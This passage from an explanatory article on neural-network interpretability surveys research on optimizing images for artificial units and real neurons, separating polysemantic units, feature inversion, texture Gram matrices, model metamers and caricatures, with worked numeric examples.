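Except for a constant, this is the log-probability of a class, with group responses divided by $\tau$ in place of logits. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the penalty on the strongest rival. With their setting of 1.6, two invented stimuli compare as follows:

| Stimulus | Target group | Other groups | Target minus mean of others | Softmax objective |
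|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 and 1 | **4.5** | 0.84 |
| B | 5 | 1 and 1 | 4 | **0.95** |

Stimulus A wins by the simple difference, although it also strongly drives the second group. The softmax objective prefers B.

### Images for neurons in a monkey's brain

With an artificial network, a researcher can optimize an image for the unit itself and measure exactly how strongly the image activates it. Neuroscientists can't compute gradients through a brain, so they optimize the image on a model fitted to real neurons, like those Gondur and colleagues used to choose photographs, and then show it to the animal. The experiment tests whether the model is right about images unlike those used to fit it, which is a hard test because optimization can exploit any error in the model.

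In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo optimized images for neural sites in V4 of macaque monkeys, modelling between 5 and 40 sites at a time. Their "stretch" objective maximized the predicted activity of one site, while their "one-hot population" objective also suppressed the other sites recorded at the same time. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the stretch images produced about 40% more activity on average than natural images did. The one-hot population objective was harder to satisfy, but for most of the neurons tested, the target's activity rose with little increase in the others.

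The models predicted responses to these images much less reliably than the successes suggest. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, reanalysed the recordings with 38 networks. For a model based on ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was above 0.6, their threshold for a good prediction, at 85% of sites on naturalistic images but only 38% on the optimized ones. Networks that were better at recognizing objects in unusual images, such as sketches, weren't reliably better at predicting neurons' responses to optimized images.

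In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) studied sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system. They made small changes to a photograph that were meant to raise activity at one site, or in a weighted combination of sites, while keeping the other responses as they were for the original photograph. This differs from suppressing the other sites, since a site that responds to the original should keep responding.

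They split the change in activity $\Delta$ into a part along the target direction $u$, which has length 1, and a side effect at right angles to it:

$$\text{intended} = \Delta \cdot u, \qquad \text{side effect} = \Delta - (\Delta \cdot u)\,u$$

If the target is (0.6, 0.8) and the activity changes by (3, 3.5), the intended part of the change has length 4.6 and the side effect is the remainder, (0.24, −0.18), which has length 0.3. Before these measurements, the activity was rescaled to remove correlations between sites and differences in their ranges.

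In one experiment with seven sites, the altered photographs raised a target site to an average of 514 spikes per second, while the originals produced at most 294. The other sites typically changed little. For mixed directions among ten sites, the intended change was about 2.5 times the side effects, after adjustment for the number of sites.

Gaziv and colleagues found that some directions were much more "available" than others, meaning that images could move the activity further along them with the same limit on side effects. The model largely predicted how the directions ranked in the monkeys, but it overestimated how far the activity would move. They tested only directions without negative weights, because attempts to lower activity had usually produced weaker effects.

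### Stimuli that tell cell types apart

Often no image can drive one neuron while silencing all others, because many neurons belong to the same functional type and whatever excites one also excites the rest. A better objective cannot fix this, so Burg and colleagues look for a *most discriminative stimulus*, which drives one type of neuron and suppresses the other types.

Since the types aren't known in advance, they assign the neurons to groups at random and optimize a stimulus for each group with the softmax objective. They then move each neuron to the group whose stimulus drives it most and repeat both steps until no neuron moves. Then they try splitting the groups and keep a split if it improves the average objective. They centre the stimulus on each neuron's receptive field, so neurons that respond to different parts of the scene can still end up in the same group.

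The method found seven groups among 2,448 mouse retinal cells, which earlier work had sorted into 17 types. The groups mostly combined types with similar functions. The method didn't separate cells that respond to a particular direction of motion, because the underlying model captures that property poorly. It also found 12 groups among 1,030 neurons in macaque V4, where the true types are unknown. The stimuli for these groups contain curves and textures. Repeated runs gave less consistent groups in V4 than in the retina, so the V4 groups are more tentative.

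In a simulation, showing each of the seven mouse stimuli nine times identified a cell's group more accurately than a standard test and took 20% less time. But Burg and colleagues didn't show the new stimuli to animals, so every response came from the model. Earlier experiments had, however, confirmed images that the same models produced for single neurons.

### Regions of the human brain

Functional MRI measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, ran two hours of film clips through InceptionV3 and collected about 78,000 activation values from 21 of its layers. For each voxel, they fitted weights that predict its response from these values. Maximizing the predicted response is then the same as maximizing a direction that spans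 many layers instead of one.

One method removes what the targets have in common before optimizing. It puts the weights for five regions on the same scale, then subtracts the average of all five from the target region's weights. The objective therefore gives the target region's prediction a weight of 0.8 and each of the other four a weight of −0.2.

Images made for voxels in the early area V2 contained high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field where those voxels should respond, while images made for face-selective voxels contained eyes and mouths. Shinkle and Lescroart then showed images made for whole regions to people in a scanner. In each of two people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for other regions. The difference was significant for three regions in one person and one region in the other. Images based on the average of four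 people's models also produced selective responses in four other people, with significant differences for three regions. These comparisons are evidence that the images are selective, but they don't show whether the images activate a region more strongly than good photographs would.

*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to make images that maximize sums and differences of brain regions' predicted responses. Maximizing a face region plus a place region produced faces among buildings, and subtracting the place region instead produced faces on plain backgrounds. A second model's predictions were consistent with these, but the scanner experiment covered only the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The generated images activated the amygdala more than neutral photographs did, but no more than the best natural photographs.

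Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of two regions more directly in *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*. They predicted how V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V4 would respond to 73,000 photographs. They then picked photographs predicted to raise both responses, lower both, or raise one and lower the other. Fine detail such as foliage was predicted to raise only V1's response, and objects on plain backgrounds, such as a plane in the sky, only V4's. Cluttered food was predicted to raise both responses, and empty skies to lower both.

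To find out which features mattered, Gifford and colleagues also ran a search that removed unnecessary detail by making the image file as small as possible once the predicted responses passed a threshold. The images for V1 alone became uniform fine patterns, and those for V4 alone became small object-like shapes on a uniform background.

Six new people then viewed the selected photographs in a scanner. Their measured responses followed the predictions, except that the photographs meant to raise V4 and lower V1 did lower V1 but didn't raise V4 significantly above its baseline.

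## How can an objective isolate one meaning of a unit that has several?

One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character, spiders and the written word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls such distinct groups of images the *facets* of a unit. Facets can be related, like the inside and outside of a grocery store, or unrelated, in which case the unit is polysemantic. Plain maximization may show only one facet or a nonsensical blend of several.

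Goh and colleagues judged 76% of 50 units from CLIP's last convolutional layer interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable facets, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. The Spider-Man unit's facets share a topic, so it isn't polysemantic in this sense, but a single picture still can't show all of them.

An early solution was to vary where the optimization starts. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) clusters the photographs that most activate a unit and uses each cluster to start a separate picture, producing, for example, several views of bell peppers. But the objective is the same for every picture, so nothing keeps the search on the facet where it began. One of the pictures seems to combine a turtle and a scuba diver.

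### Rewarding one route to the unit

Goh and colleagues changed the objective instead. They collect images with a theme, such as faces, and train a linear probe on an earlier layer to distinguish them from ordinary photographs, much as TCAV does for a concept. The probe's weights form a vector $w$. Let $g(x)$ be that layer's activations for the image $x$, and let $f$ be the computation that leads from there to the unit. The appendix of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives the objective as

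$$f(g(x)) + w^\top \big( g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x)) \big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term is the unit's own activation. In the second term, multiplying the earlier activations by the unit's gradient $\nabla f$ estimates how much each of them contributes to the unit, as in the attributions for tense images. The probe's weights then reward the contributions that are typical of faces.

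Adding the probe's score, $w^\top g(x)$, to the unit's activation would be simpler. To see the difference, suppose there is a Spider-Man unit and an earlier layer with two channels, one for masks and one for bare faces. The unit has a weight of 2 on masks and 0 on bare faces, so its gradient is always (2, 0). The probe, trained on ordinary portraits, has weights (0.5, 3).

| Image | Activations | Unit | Unit plus probe score | Faceted objective |
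|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | (4, 0) | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 + 4 = **12** |
| Bare face | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 + 12 = **12** | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Adding the probe's score selects the bare face, which doesn't activate the unit at all. The faceted objective selects the mask, because the gradient for bare faces is zero, which cancels the probe's large weight. Goh and colleagues found that the version with the gradient gave far better pictures, and they believe this filtering is the reason, but they give no measurements.

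If the unit is a weighted sum of the earlier activations $h_i$ with weights $a_i$, the two objectives become

$$\sum_i (a_i + w_i)\,h_i \quad \text{(adding the probe's score)}, \qquad \sum_i a_i(1 + w_i)\,h_i \quad \text{(faceted)}$$

The faceted objective rescales the unit's own weights, so it can't add an input whose weight is zero. If the Spider-Man unit also had a weight of 2 on a channel for lettering, and the probe's weight on that channel was −0.5, lettering would have a weight of 1 and masks 3, so the picture would favour masks over lettering. In a real network the gradient changes with the image, so the rescaling changes during the search.

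The length of $w$ also matters, because a probe weight below −1 makes the factor $1 + w_i$ negative. This is useful for suppressing an unwanted facet, but it also reverses the sign of the weight on inputs that inhibit the unit. If $a_i = -2$ and $w_i = -3$, for example, the new weight is +4, and the objective increases with an input that lowers the unit's activation.

### Facets of CLIP's units

OpenAI's summary of the research shows units through six facets: text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature. The appendix also mentions pose. The architecture, indoor and nature images came from SUN397, a collection of labelled scenes, and the face images came from two collections of face photographs.

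Emotion units are the clearest examples. A happiness unit responds to both smiles and words like "joy". The face facet of emotion units shows the matching expressions, including smiling, crying and wide-eyed shock. Region units respond to country names, buildings, clothing, wildlife and the faces of the region's most common ethnicity, so several of the themes apply to them too.

Some polysemantic units in CLIP have meanings that overlap in one facet. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which look similar as written words but have little else in common. Goh and colleagues call such meanings "conjoined" and suggest they may be left over from a stage of training when the network couldn't tell the words apart, but haven't ruled out coincidence.

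### Would any unit produce a face?

Most units in a late layer probably have at least a small positive weight on something face-like, and a strong probe can magnify it. Suppose a wheel detector has a weight of 2 on wheels and 0.1 on faces, and the probe's weights are −1 and 30. The faceted weights are then 0 and 3.1, so wheels no longer count toward the objective and the picture shows a face. If that face has activations of (0, 4), the unit's value is only 0.4, while a wheel with activations of (4, 0) gives 8. Reporting the unit's own value for both the finished picture and the plain maximized picture would reveal this problem.

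The probe can also add features of its own. Part of the face set came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of close-up portraits, so the probe may have learned the framing of a portrait as well as the face. The gradient removes such details only if they don't contribute to the unit. Using the same probe with many unrelated units would help identify them, because anything that appears in all the pictures probably comes from the probe.

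The experimenter's choice of themes also limits the method. CLIP has a finance unit that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The text facet could show the dollar signs, but none of the themes listed above obviously matches a piggy bank.

Researchers can use real images to check whether a facet matters to a unit. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images across the whole range of activations, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They did the same with over 400 images for a unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags and country names produced the strongest activations, but the much more common medium activations seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. A maximized picture would probably miss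 this difference, whichever facet it showed. The method also misses rare categories that don't activate the unit, because their images get lost among the many with activations near zero.

Experiments on CLIP's output also support the text facet. Goh and colleagues found units that respond to certain words, then wrote those words on 1,000 photographs, covering about 7% of the pixels. Adding "trash" changed the classification to "waste container" 95% of the time, and adding "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" 36% of the time.

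*Feature Visualization* optimizes several images for a unit at once and rewards them for differing from one another. For one unit, this revealed several kinds of ball without anyone having to name them in advance. The reward can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, though Goh and colleagues report much better pictures when the images have to differ in their contributions to the unit instead of their activations.

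### Clustering the causes of an activation

Contributions can also reveal a unit's meanings without a theme. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, take the 100 photographs that most activate a unit $k$ and calculate the contribution of each unit $i$ in the layer before:

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

This is the product $g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))$ again, with $g$ ending one layer before the unit. They then cluster the 100 contribution vectors with k-means. If a unit responds to two unrelated things, different earlier units should be responsible for each, and the vectors should form two clusters.

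In a ResNet-50, clustering by contributions separated hairy dogs from mazes, lipstick from boars and printed letters from orcas. It also gave groups of photographs that looked more alike, as measured by CLIP, than clustering by activations did. Activations depend on everything in a photograph. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, and its photographs had very different activations depending on whether they also contained a boat or an airplane, even though neither affected the unit's response.

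The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, and a unit with three meanings splits badly into two. Most units don't need splitting. Only a few hundred of the 2,048 that Dreyer and colleagues examined in the ResNet-50 became much more coherent when split. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a score for finding the units that need splitting before applying a method like PURE, which takes more computation.

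PURE produces groups of photographs, not an objective. One way to turn a group into a picture would be to use its average contributions as $w$ in the faceted objective. Another would be to use the photographs as references for the method in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025). *VITAL* makes an image whose earlier activations, multiplied by their relevance to the unit, have the same distribution as those of the reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit. For each channel, it sorts both sets of values and minimizes the mean squared difference. If the image has the values 1, 5 and 2 and the reference has 6, 0 and 3, it compares 1, 2, 5 with 0, 3, 6 and gets a mean squared difference of 1.

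Sorting ignores where a pattern appears but penalizes having too many copies of it. The relevance scores keep out things that occur alongside the target, such as the grass behind a bird when the unit detects beaks. However, the picture depends heavily on the reference photographs, so it may be less informative about how the unit responds to anything unlike them.

### Splitting the unit itself

Another approach is to change the network so that each meaning has its own unit, and then maximize that unit as usual. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) remove connections while keeping a unit's activations on chosen images as close as possible to the original. They score each connection by the average size of its activation multiplied by the gradient, and keep the highest-scoring ones. For one unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, 13 of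 12,864 connections were enough to give activations closely correlated with the original ones. For a unit that responds to both terriers and metal objects, they clustered the images and found a separate set of connections for each meaning. Maximizing the unit with only one set in place should show only one meaning.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) split a channel without changing the network's output. They look for a channel that matters for two classes and average its incoming contributions over the photographs of each class. If the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5, they count the channel as polysemantic and make three copies of it. The first copy omits the weights used mainly for the second class, and the second omits those used mainly for the first. The third keeps only the shared weights, and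 the network subtracts this copy because the first two both include those weights.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, remove the need for class labels. They cluster the contributions with an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself, and divide each shared weight equally among the parts. For an invented channel that detects clocks and cauliflowers, the two methods split the weights as follows:

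| Earlier channel | Original weight | Hesse: clock | Hesse: cauliflower | Hesse: subtracted copy | DUNE: clock | DUNE: cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Florets | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Either way, the parts add up to the original channel, and maximizing one part is the same as maximizing a direction in the previous layer.

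Hesse and colleagues demonstrate this on a real ResNet-50 channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. The original channel's picture mixes the two, while each new channel's picture mostly shows one. Faint cauliflower patterns remain in the clock picture, perhaps because of shared weights. Across all the polysemantic channels they found in that layer, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation on images of its own class and −21% on images of the other class, and the second averaged 125% and −9%. These averages are good evidence that the split works on photographs, but the optimized pictures cover only one channel.

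Bağcı and colleagues tested their method on DINOv2 using photographs only. They measured how similar a unit's top 100 images are and how well a single concept predicts its activation, both on a scale up to 100, along with the network's accuracy on ImageNet:

| Units | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit, a sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
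| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The similarity score may favour DUNE because it compares images using the same network's activations, much as LPIPS may favour k-means clusters. When three vision-language models compared sets of top images instead, they selected DUNE's units in 67% of pairs, compared with 43% for the original units. A form of matrix factorization did better, at 78%, but using it lowered the network's accuracy to 78.3%.

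Bağcı and colleagues also suppressed the parts of units linked to an object, such as a cake, in a model that describes images. This removed the object from the description and preserved more of the other objects than suppressing whole units or sparse autoencoder latents did. But the method splits each unit separately, so parts of different units may represent the same thing.

It isn't always clear whether a unit has two meanings. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit that responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmill and dog photographs in separate groups, but the unit seems to detect the triangular shape they share, so splitting it into a windmill unit and a dog unit would hide what it detects.

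## What does a layer preserve of a particular image?

Feature inversion uses one photograph's activations as a target to match. A researcher runs the photograph through the network and stores a layer's activations, then starts from random noise and changes the image until its activations are as close as possible to the stored ones. (A caricature exaggerates the stored activations instead of matching them.)

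Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this method to deep networks in 2015 and extended the work in 2016. With $x_0$ for the photograph and $A$ again for the layer's activations, the search minimizes

$$\frac{\|A(x) - A(x_0)\|^2}{\|A(x_0)\|^2}$$

plus regularizers for smoothness and moderate pixel values. An exact match gives an error of 0, and an image that activates nothing in the layer gives an error of 1. The division makes errors comparable between layers with small and large activations.

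### Why several restarts matter

Suppose a layer has a single unit that adds up two pixels. A photograph with the pixels (2, 8) gives 10, and so does every other image whose pixels add up to 10. The gradient always changes both pixels by the same amount, so the result depends on where the search starts:

| Starting image | Result without a regularizer | Result with a small penalty on squared pixel values |
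|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (5, 5) | about (5, 5) |
| (4, 0) | (7, 3) | about (5, 5) |
| (−2, 6) | (1, 9) | about (5, 5) |

Without a regularizer, the results divide the same sum differently among the pixels, and the unit's output depends only on the sum. The regularizer makes all the results agree, but none of them is the original photograph. Differences between equally good reconstructions are therefore good evidence of what a layer discards, while agreement is weaker evidence of what it preserves.

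The reconstructions have to be equally good, because a search can get stuck. To check this, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's activations for 24 photographs, using 24 random starts for each. The standard deviation of the error was about 0.02 or less, except with their strongest regularization.

### From early layers to class scores

With weak regularization, the average error on 100 ImageNet photographs was between 10 and 20%, even for AlexNet's deepest layers. This match is not especially close, because the formula squares both lengths, so an error of 20% means that the remaining distance is about 45% of the target vector's length. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore also checked whether the network assigned the reconstruction to the same class as the photograph. With regularization suited to each layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases.

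The first few layers preserved enough information to recover the photograph almost exactly. Later convolutional layers preserved details of the individual animal or object, but with increasing blur. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers near the output, whose units receive input from the whole image, were mixtures of parts similar but not identical to the original ones. Even the 1,000 class scores preserved some details of the particular photograph.

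Restarting the reconstruction on a deeper network, VGG-VD-16, showed what its layers do not preserve. In reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer, the bird's legs were in slightly different positions each time. Reconstructions from a fully connected layer contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different places and sizes. For an abstract painting, the texture stayed the same, but the edges and coloured patches were in different places. The deepest layers evidently represent a photograph and a scrambled arrangement of its parts in almost the same way.

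Mahendran and Vedaldi also showed 13 people pairs of reconstructions and asked which image's content was easier to understand. The reconstructions were made from 25 photographs at four AlexNet layers, with no, weak or strong regularization. People preferred at least some regularization at every layer, and strong regularization for the deepest ones. These preferences measure how readable the reconstructions are, not how faithful. Errors varied most between restarts at the strongest setting, so some of the differences between reconstructions from the deepest layers may come from the search.

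One can also invert part of a layer by leaving the other activations out of the error. In CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the early filters form two separate groups. Inverting one group recovered mostly colour, and the other mostly sharp edges and brightness.

### Training a decoder to predict the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to predict ImageNet photographs from their activations. Training minimized the squared error between predicted and real pixels. The prediction that minimizes this error is the average of all the photographs that could have produced the activations.

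In the two-pixel example, suppose that half of the real photographs with a sum of 10 are (2, 8) and the other half are (8, 2). The decoder would output the average, (5, 5). In a real image, this averaging appears as blur, and the amount of blur indicates how much the layer ignores. But if 90% of the photographs were (2, 8), the decoder would output (2.6, 7.4). It would seem to have recovered the order of the two pixels from the layer, although the order comes entirely from the training photographs.

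Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this effect with HOG, a hand-designed description of edge directions that they computed from greyscale images. The decoder still often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly. It must have recognized them and supplied their usual colours, though it occasionally got a colour wrong.

When they changed the colour of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue, the decoder could recover the colour from AlexNet's class scores alone. Blue apples are unusual, so the decoder was probably not relying on prior knowledge of apples from its training set. Most of this information was in the scores of classes that the network did not favour, and removing the five highest scores made little difference to the reconstruction.

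Decoders recovered colour and approximate position from AlexNet's higher layers, but the optimized reconstructions lost both. One possible reason is that optimization puts little weight on information that barely changes the layer's values. If one unit's value is 10 times an object's size and another's is 0.1 times its redness, getting the size wrong by 1 adds 100 to the squared distance, but getting the redness wrong by 1 adds only 0.01. A search could easily stop before correcting the redness, but a decoder can learn to amplify the redness unit. So a property that varies between optimized reconstructions may still be present in the layer but have little effect on the distance.

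### Matching channel correlations

Instead of matching every activation, an objective can match how strongly pairs of channels are active together. This is the basis of texture synthesis by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. For channels $c$ and $d$, they multiply the two activations at each position $p$ and add up the products:

$$G_{cd} = \sum_p A_{p,c}\, A_{p,d}$$

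These numbers form the *Gram matrix* of the layer. In the 2 × 2 layer from the first section, channel 1 has the activations 3, 0, 1 and 2, and channel 2 has 1, 2, 4 and 0. The Gram matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 7 \\ 7 & 21 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the 7 is 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 0. Moving whole positions around, with both of their activations, doesn't change the matrix. But swapping the 1 and the 4 in channel 2 alone changes the 7 to 13, because the two channels now have their high values in the same place. The matrix therefore discards where things are but preserves which features occur together.

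Gatys and colleagues started from noise and minimized the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the generated image and the original, summed over several layers of the 19-layer network VGG-19. Matching only the lowest layer produced images close to structured noise, while matching all layers up to the fourth pooling step produced textures almost indistinguishable from the originals. For an ordinary photograph, the result preserved small regions but scrambled their arrangement. Including deeper layers made the preserved regions larger.

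This loss of arrangement barely affects recognition. A linear classifier given only the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer had the right class among its top five predictions 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. This is consistent with the scrambled parts in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions. Some position information is still preserved. A yellow box in the lower left corner of one source image reappeared near the same corner in the synthesized texture, apparently because some channels respond to the zero padding at the border.

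Style transfer combines both kinds of matching. It matches the deep activations of one image and the Gram matrices of another at shallower layers, so a photograph of a street can take on the texture of a painting. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest using style transfer to study invariance, since it can produce very different images that share the same deep activations. Gram matrices are also used in ordinary feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* encourages varied pictures by rewarding lower cosine similarity between their Gram matrices.

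A convincing texture is weak evidence about what a network has learned. Gatys and colleagues reported that synthesis failed with random weights and concluded that training was crucial. A year later, *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) produced good textures from a single layer of untrained filters. The best version used 1,024 filters from 3 to 55 pixels wide, and its textures sometimes looked better than the trained network's. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suspect that the earlier attempt failed because the optimizer stopped too soon. For some regular grids, their images even matched VGG-19's Gram matrices better than images optimized to match them, so the optimization on VGG-19 must have stopped short of the best match.

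De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested whether Gram matrices group textures as people do. They computed the matrices for 5,640 images in 47 categories that people had labelled with words such as "striped" and "bumpy", then used an algorithm to sort the matrices into 47 clusters. Across 12 networks, the clusters captured at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits needed to identify the category. Networks that better predicted brain activity and human object recognition did no better. The clustering did not use the labels, so a classifier trained on them might extract more from the same matrices.

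### Inverting adversarially trained networks

Starting an inversion from another photograph instead of noise is a harder test of what a layer preserves. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two photographs and, without a regularizer, changed the first until its activations in the last layer before the class scores closely matched those of the second. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result often still looked like the first photograph.

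This is consistent with the recognizable reconstructions that Mahendran and Vedaldi got from AlexNet. Many images produce nearly the same activations, and the starting point and regularizer determine which one the search finds.

The result was different for networks with adversarial training. At each step, this training searches for the small change to a photograph that most harms the network's prediction, then teaches the network to classify the changed photograph correctly. These changes had a length of at most 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. When Engstrom and colleagues inverted such a network, the result resembled the second photograph whatever the starting image was, even when the second photograph came from a class that the network had not trained on. They couldn't match the activations closely while staying near the starting photograph, even when they allowed much larger changes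 than in training.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 92.4% on a simplified nine-class version of ImageNet and from 76.1% to 57.9% on the full 1,000 classes. Ordinary activation maximization of single units in the last layer of the adversarially trained networks also gave recognizable patterns, without a regularizer. But Engstrom and colleagues judged the images by eye and didn't test them on people. And a clear picture from an adversarially trained network is evidence about that network, not about an ordinarily trained one with the same architecture.

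### Images that only the network recognizes

In perception research, *metamers* are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model metamers" for images that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a given photograph. If the network discards only what people ignore, people should still recognize what such an image shows.

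They made metamers from 400 photographs, 25 in each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Each search started from noise and took 24,000 steps, without a regularizer. A metamer counted as a success only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and if, by three different measures, its activations matched the photograph's better than the activations of randomly paired training images matched each other. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons.

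People's recognition of metamers from ordinary networks fell with depth and came close to chance (one in 16) at the last stages. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognized about 89% of the unaltered photographs. The activations generally matched well, and the quality of the match didn't predict how recognizable a metamer was, so failed searches don't explain the poor recognition.

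Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize, though those from late stages were still harder to recognize than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not help in the same way. Feather and colleagues also tried Mahendran and Vedaldi's regularizers on an ordinary AlexNet, which improved recognition, but less than adversarial training did. A regularizer can therefore make a layer's invariances look more human than they are, so Feather and colleagues left regularizers out of their main experiments.

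A network that is more robust to adversarial examples doesn't necessarily have more recognizable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. A version of AlexNet that reduces artifacts from lowering the resolution was about as robust as one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, but its metamers were much easier to recognize.

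The metamers that people couldn't recognize were often unrecognizable to other networks too. This suggests that each network has invariances of its own that the task doesn't require. If so, an image that has to match the original in several networks at once should be more recognizable, because it can't rely on the invariances of just one. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found this for late layers of convolutional networks, using a search that switches between networks every few steps.

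A metamer is one sample of the images that a layer treats as equivalent, and the search may find some kinds more often than others. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a gradient-free search, which were much further from the original photograph. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks also recognized these images far better than they recognized metamers. Unrecognizable metamers therefore show that some of the images a network treats as equivalent to a photograph are meaningless, but not that most of them are.

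Passing the test doesn't show much on its own. A layer that copied the pixels would have perfectly recognizable metamers, but it would do nothing to help the network recognize what is in the image.

### Current vision encoders

Recent work applies inversion to encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, whose image features many other systems use. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) tested how much noise they could add to a layer's activations and still recover the image. They added random noise to the activations for 64 ImageNet photographs, then searched for images that matched the noisy activations. They measured differences as 1 minus the correlation, so 0 means perfect correlation and 1 means none.

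In the lower layers of VGG-19, disturbing the activations by up to 0.7 could still give images within 0.1 of the originals. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP showed similar patterns, while deeper layers tolerated less disturbance.

Redundancy can explain this result. Suppose a layer copies a pixel value of 5 into four channels, and noise changes the activations to (9, 3, 6, 2). No pixel value produces exactly these activations, but the one with the smallest squared error is their average, which is still 5. Consistent with this, Onoo and colleagues found that layers with more activations generally tolerated more noise, although the relationship weakened in higher layers. An image can therefore be recoverable even after its activations change a lot. Very different images can also produce nearly identical activations.

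They also found that images of pure noise tolerated no disturbance in VGG-19, and took this as a sign that tolerance reflects how well a network has learned an image. But their searches used a regularizer that resists noise, which may have made such images hard to recover. In deeper layers, photographs that VGG-19 classified correctly tolerated more disturbance than those it misclassified, though this comparison had only eight photographs in each group.

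*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) compares reconstructions from the encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and two versions of SigLIP. It also changes the features before reconstructing the image. For SigLIP 2, it applies a linear transformation designed to have the same effect as swapping the red and blue values of every pixel, then compares the resulting image with a reconstruction of a photograph whose colours were swapped directly. If the two match, the encoder preserves colour and represents it in a way that a single linear operation can change for any image.

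## How do caricatures show what a layer sees in an image?

A caricature is an image optimized to exaggerate a layer's activations for a photograph, rather than to reproduce them as feature inversion does. If the layer responds slightly to a fox's head, the head should be more prominent in the caricature than in the photograph.

Mahendran and Vedaldi gave an explicit formula for this in 2016, inspired by the pictures in *Inceptionism*. They start from the photograph $x_0$ and, with their usual regularizers, maximize

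$$\frac{\langle A(x), W \rangle}{\|W\|^2}, \qquad W = \max\{0, A(x_0)\}$$

The photograph's positive activations serve as fixed weights, and every other unit gets a weight of zero. Because of the division, the photograph always scores 1, so the objective stays similar in size to the regularizers at any layer.

They applied this to a photograph of a red fox, using VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet but with more filters. For the first block of layers, the caricature was just the photograph with more saturated colours. The second convolutional layer brought out long, straight structures, the fourth brought out round ones, and the fifth brought out the fox's head. The fully connected layers produced mixtures of fox heads, several of them in the background.

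We would expect the saturated colours from a nearly linear layer. If $A(x) = Bx$ for some matrix $B$ and we ignore the cut at zero, the gradient is proportional to $B^\top B x_0$, a filtered copy of the photograph. Each step then adds more of the photograph to itself. The extra heads are consistent with the inversion results. The fully connected layers preserved little about position, so a head in the background can also raise the score. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the caricatures by eye, but they report similar results for several other images and for VGG-VD-16.

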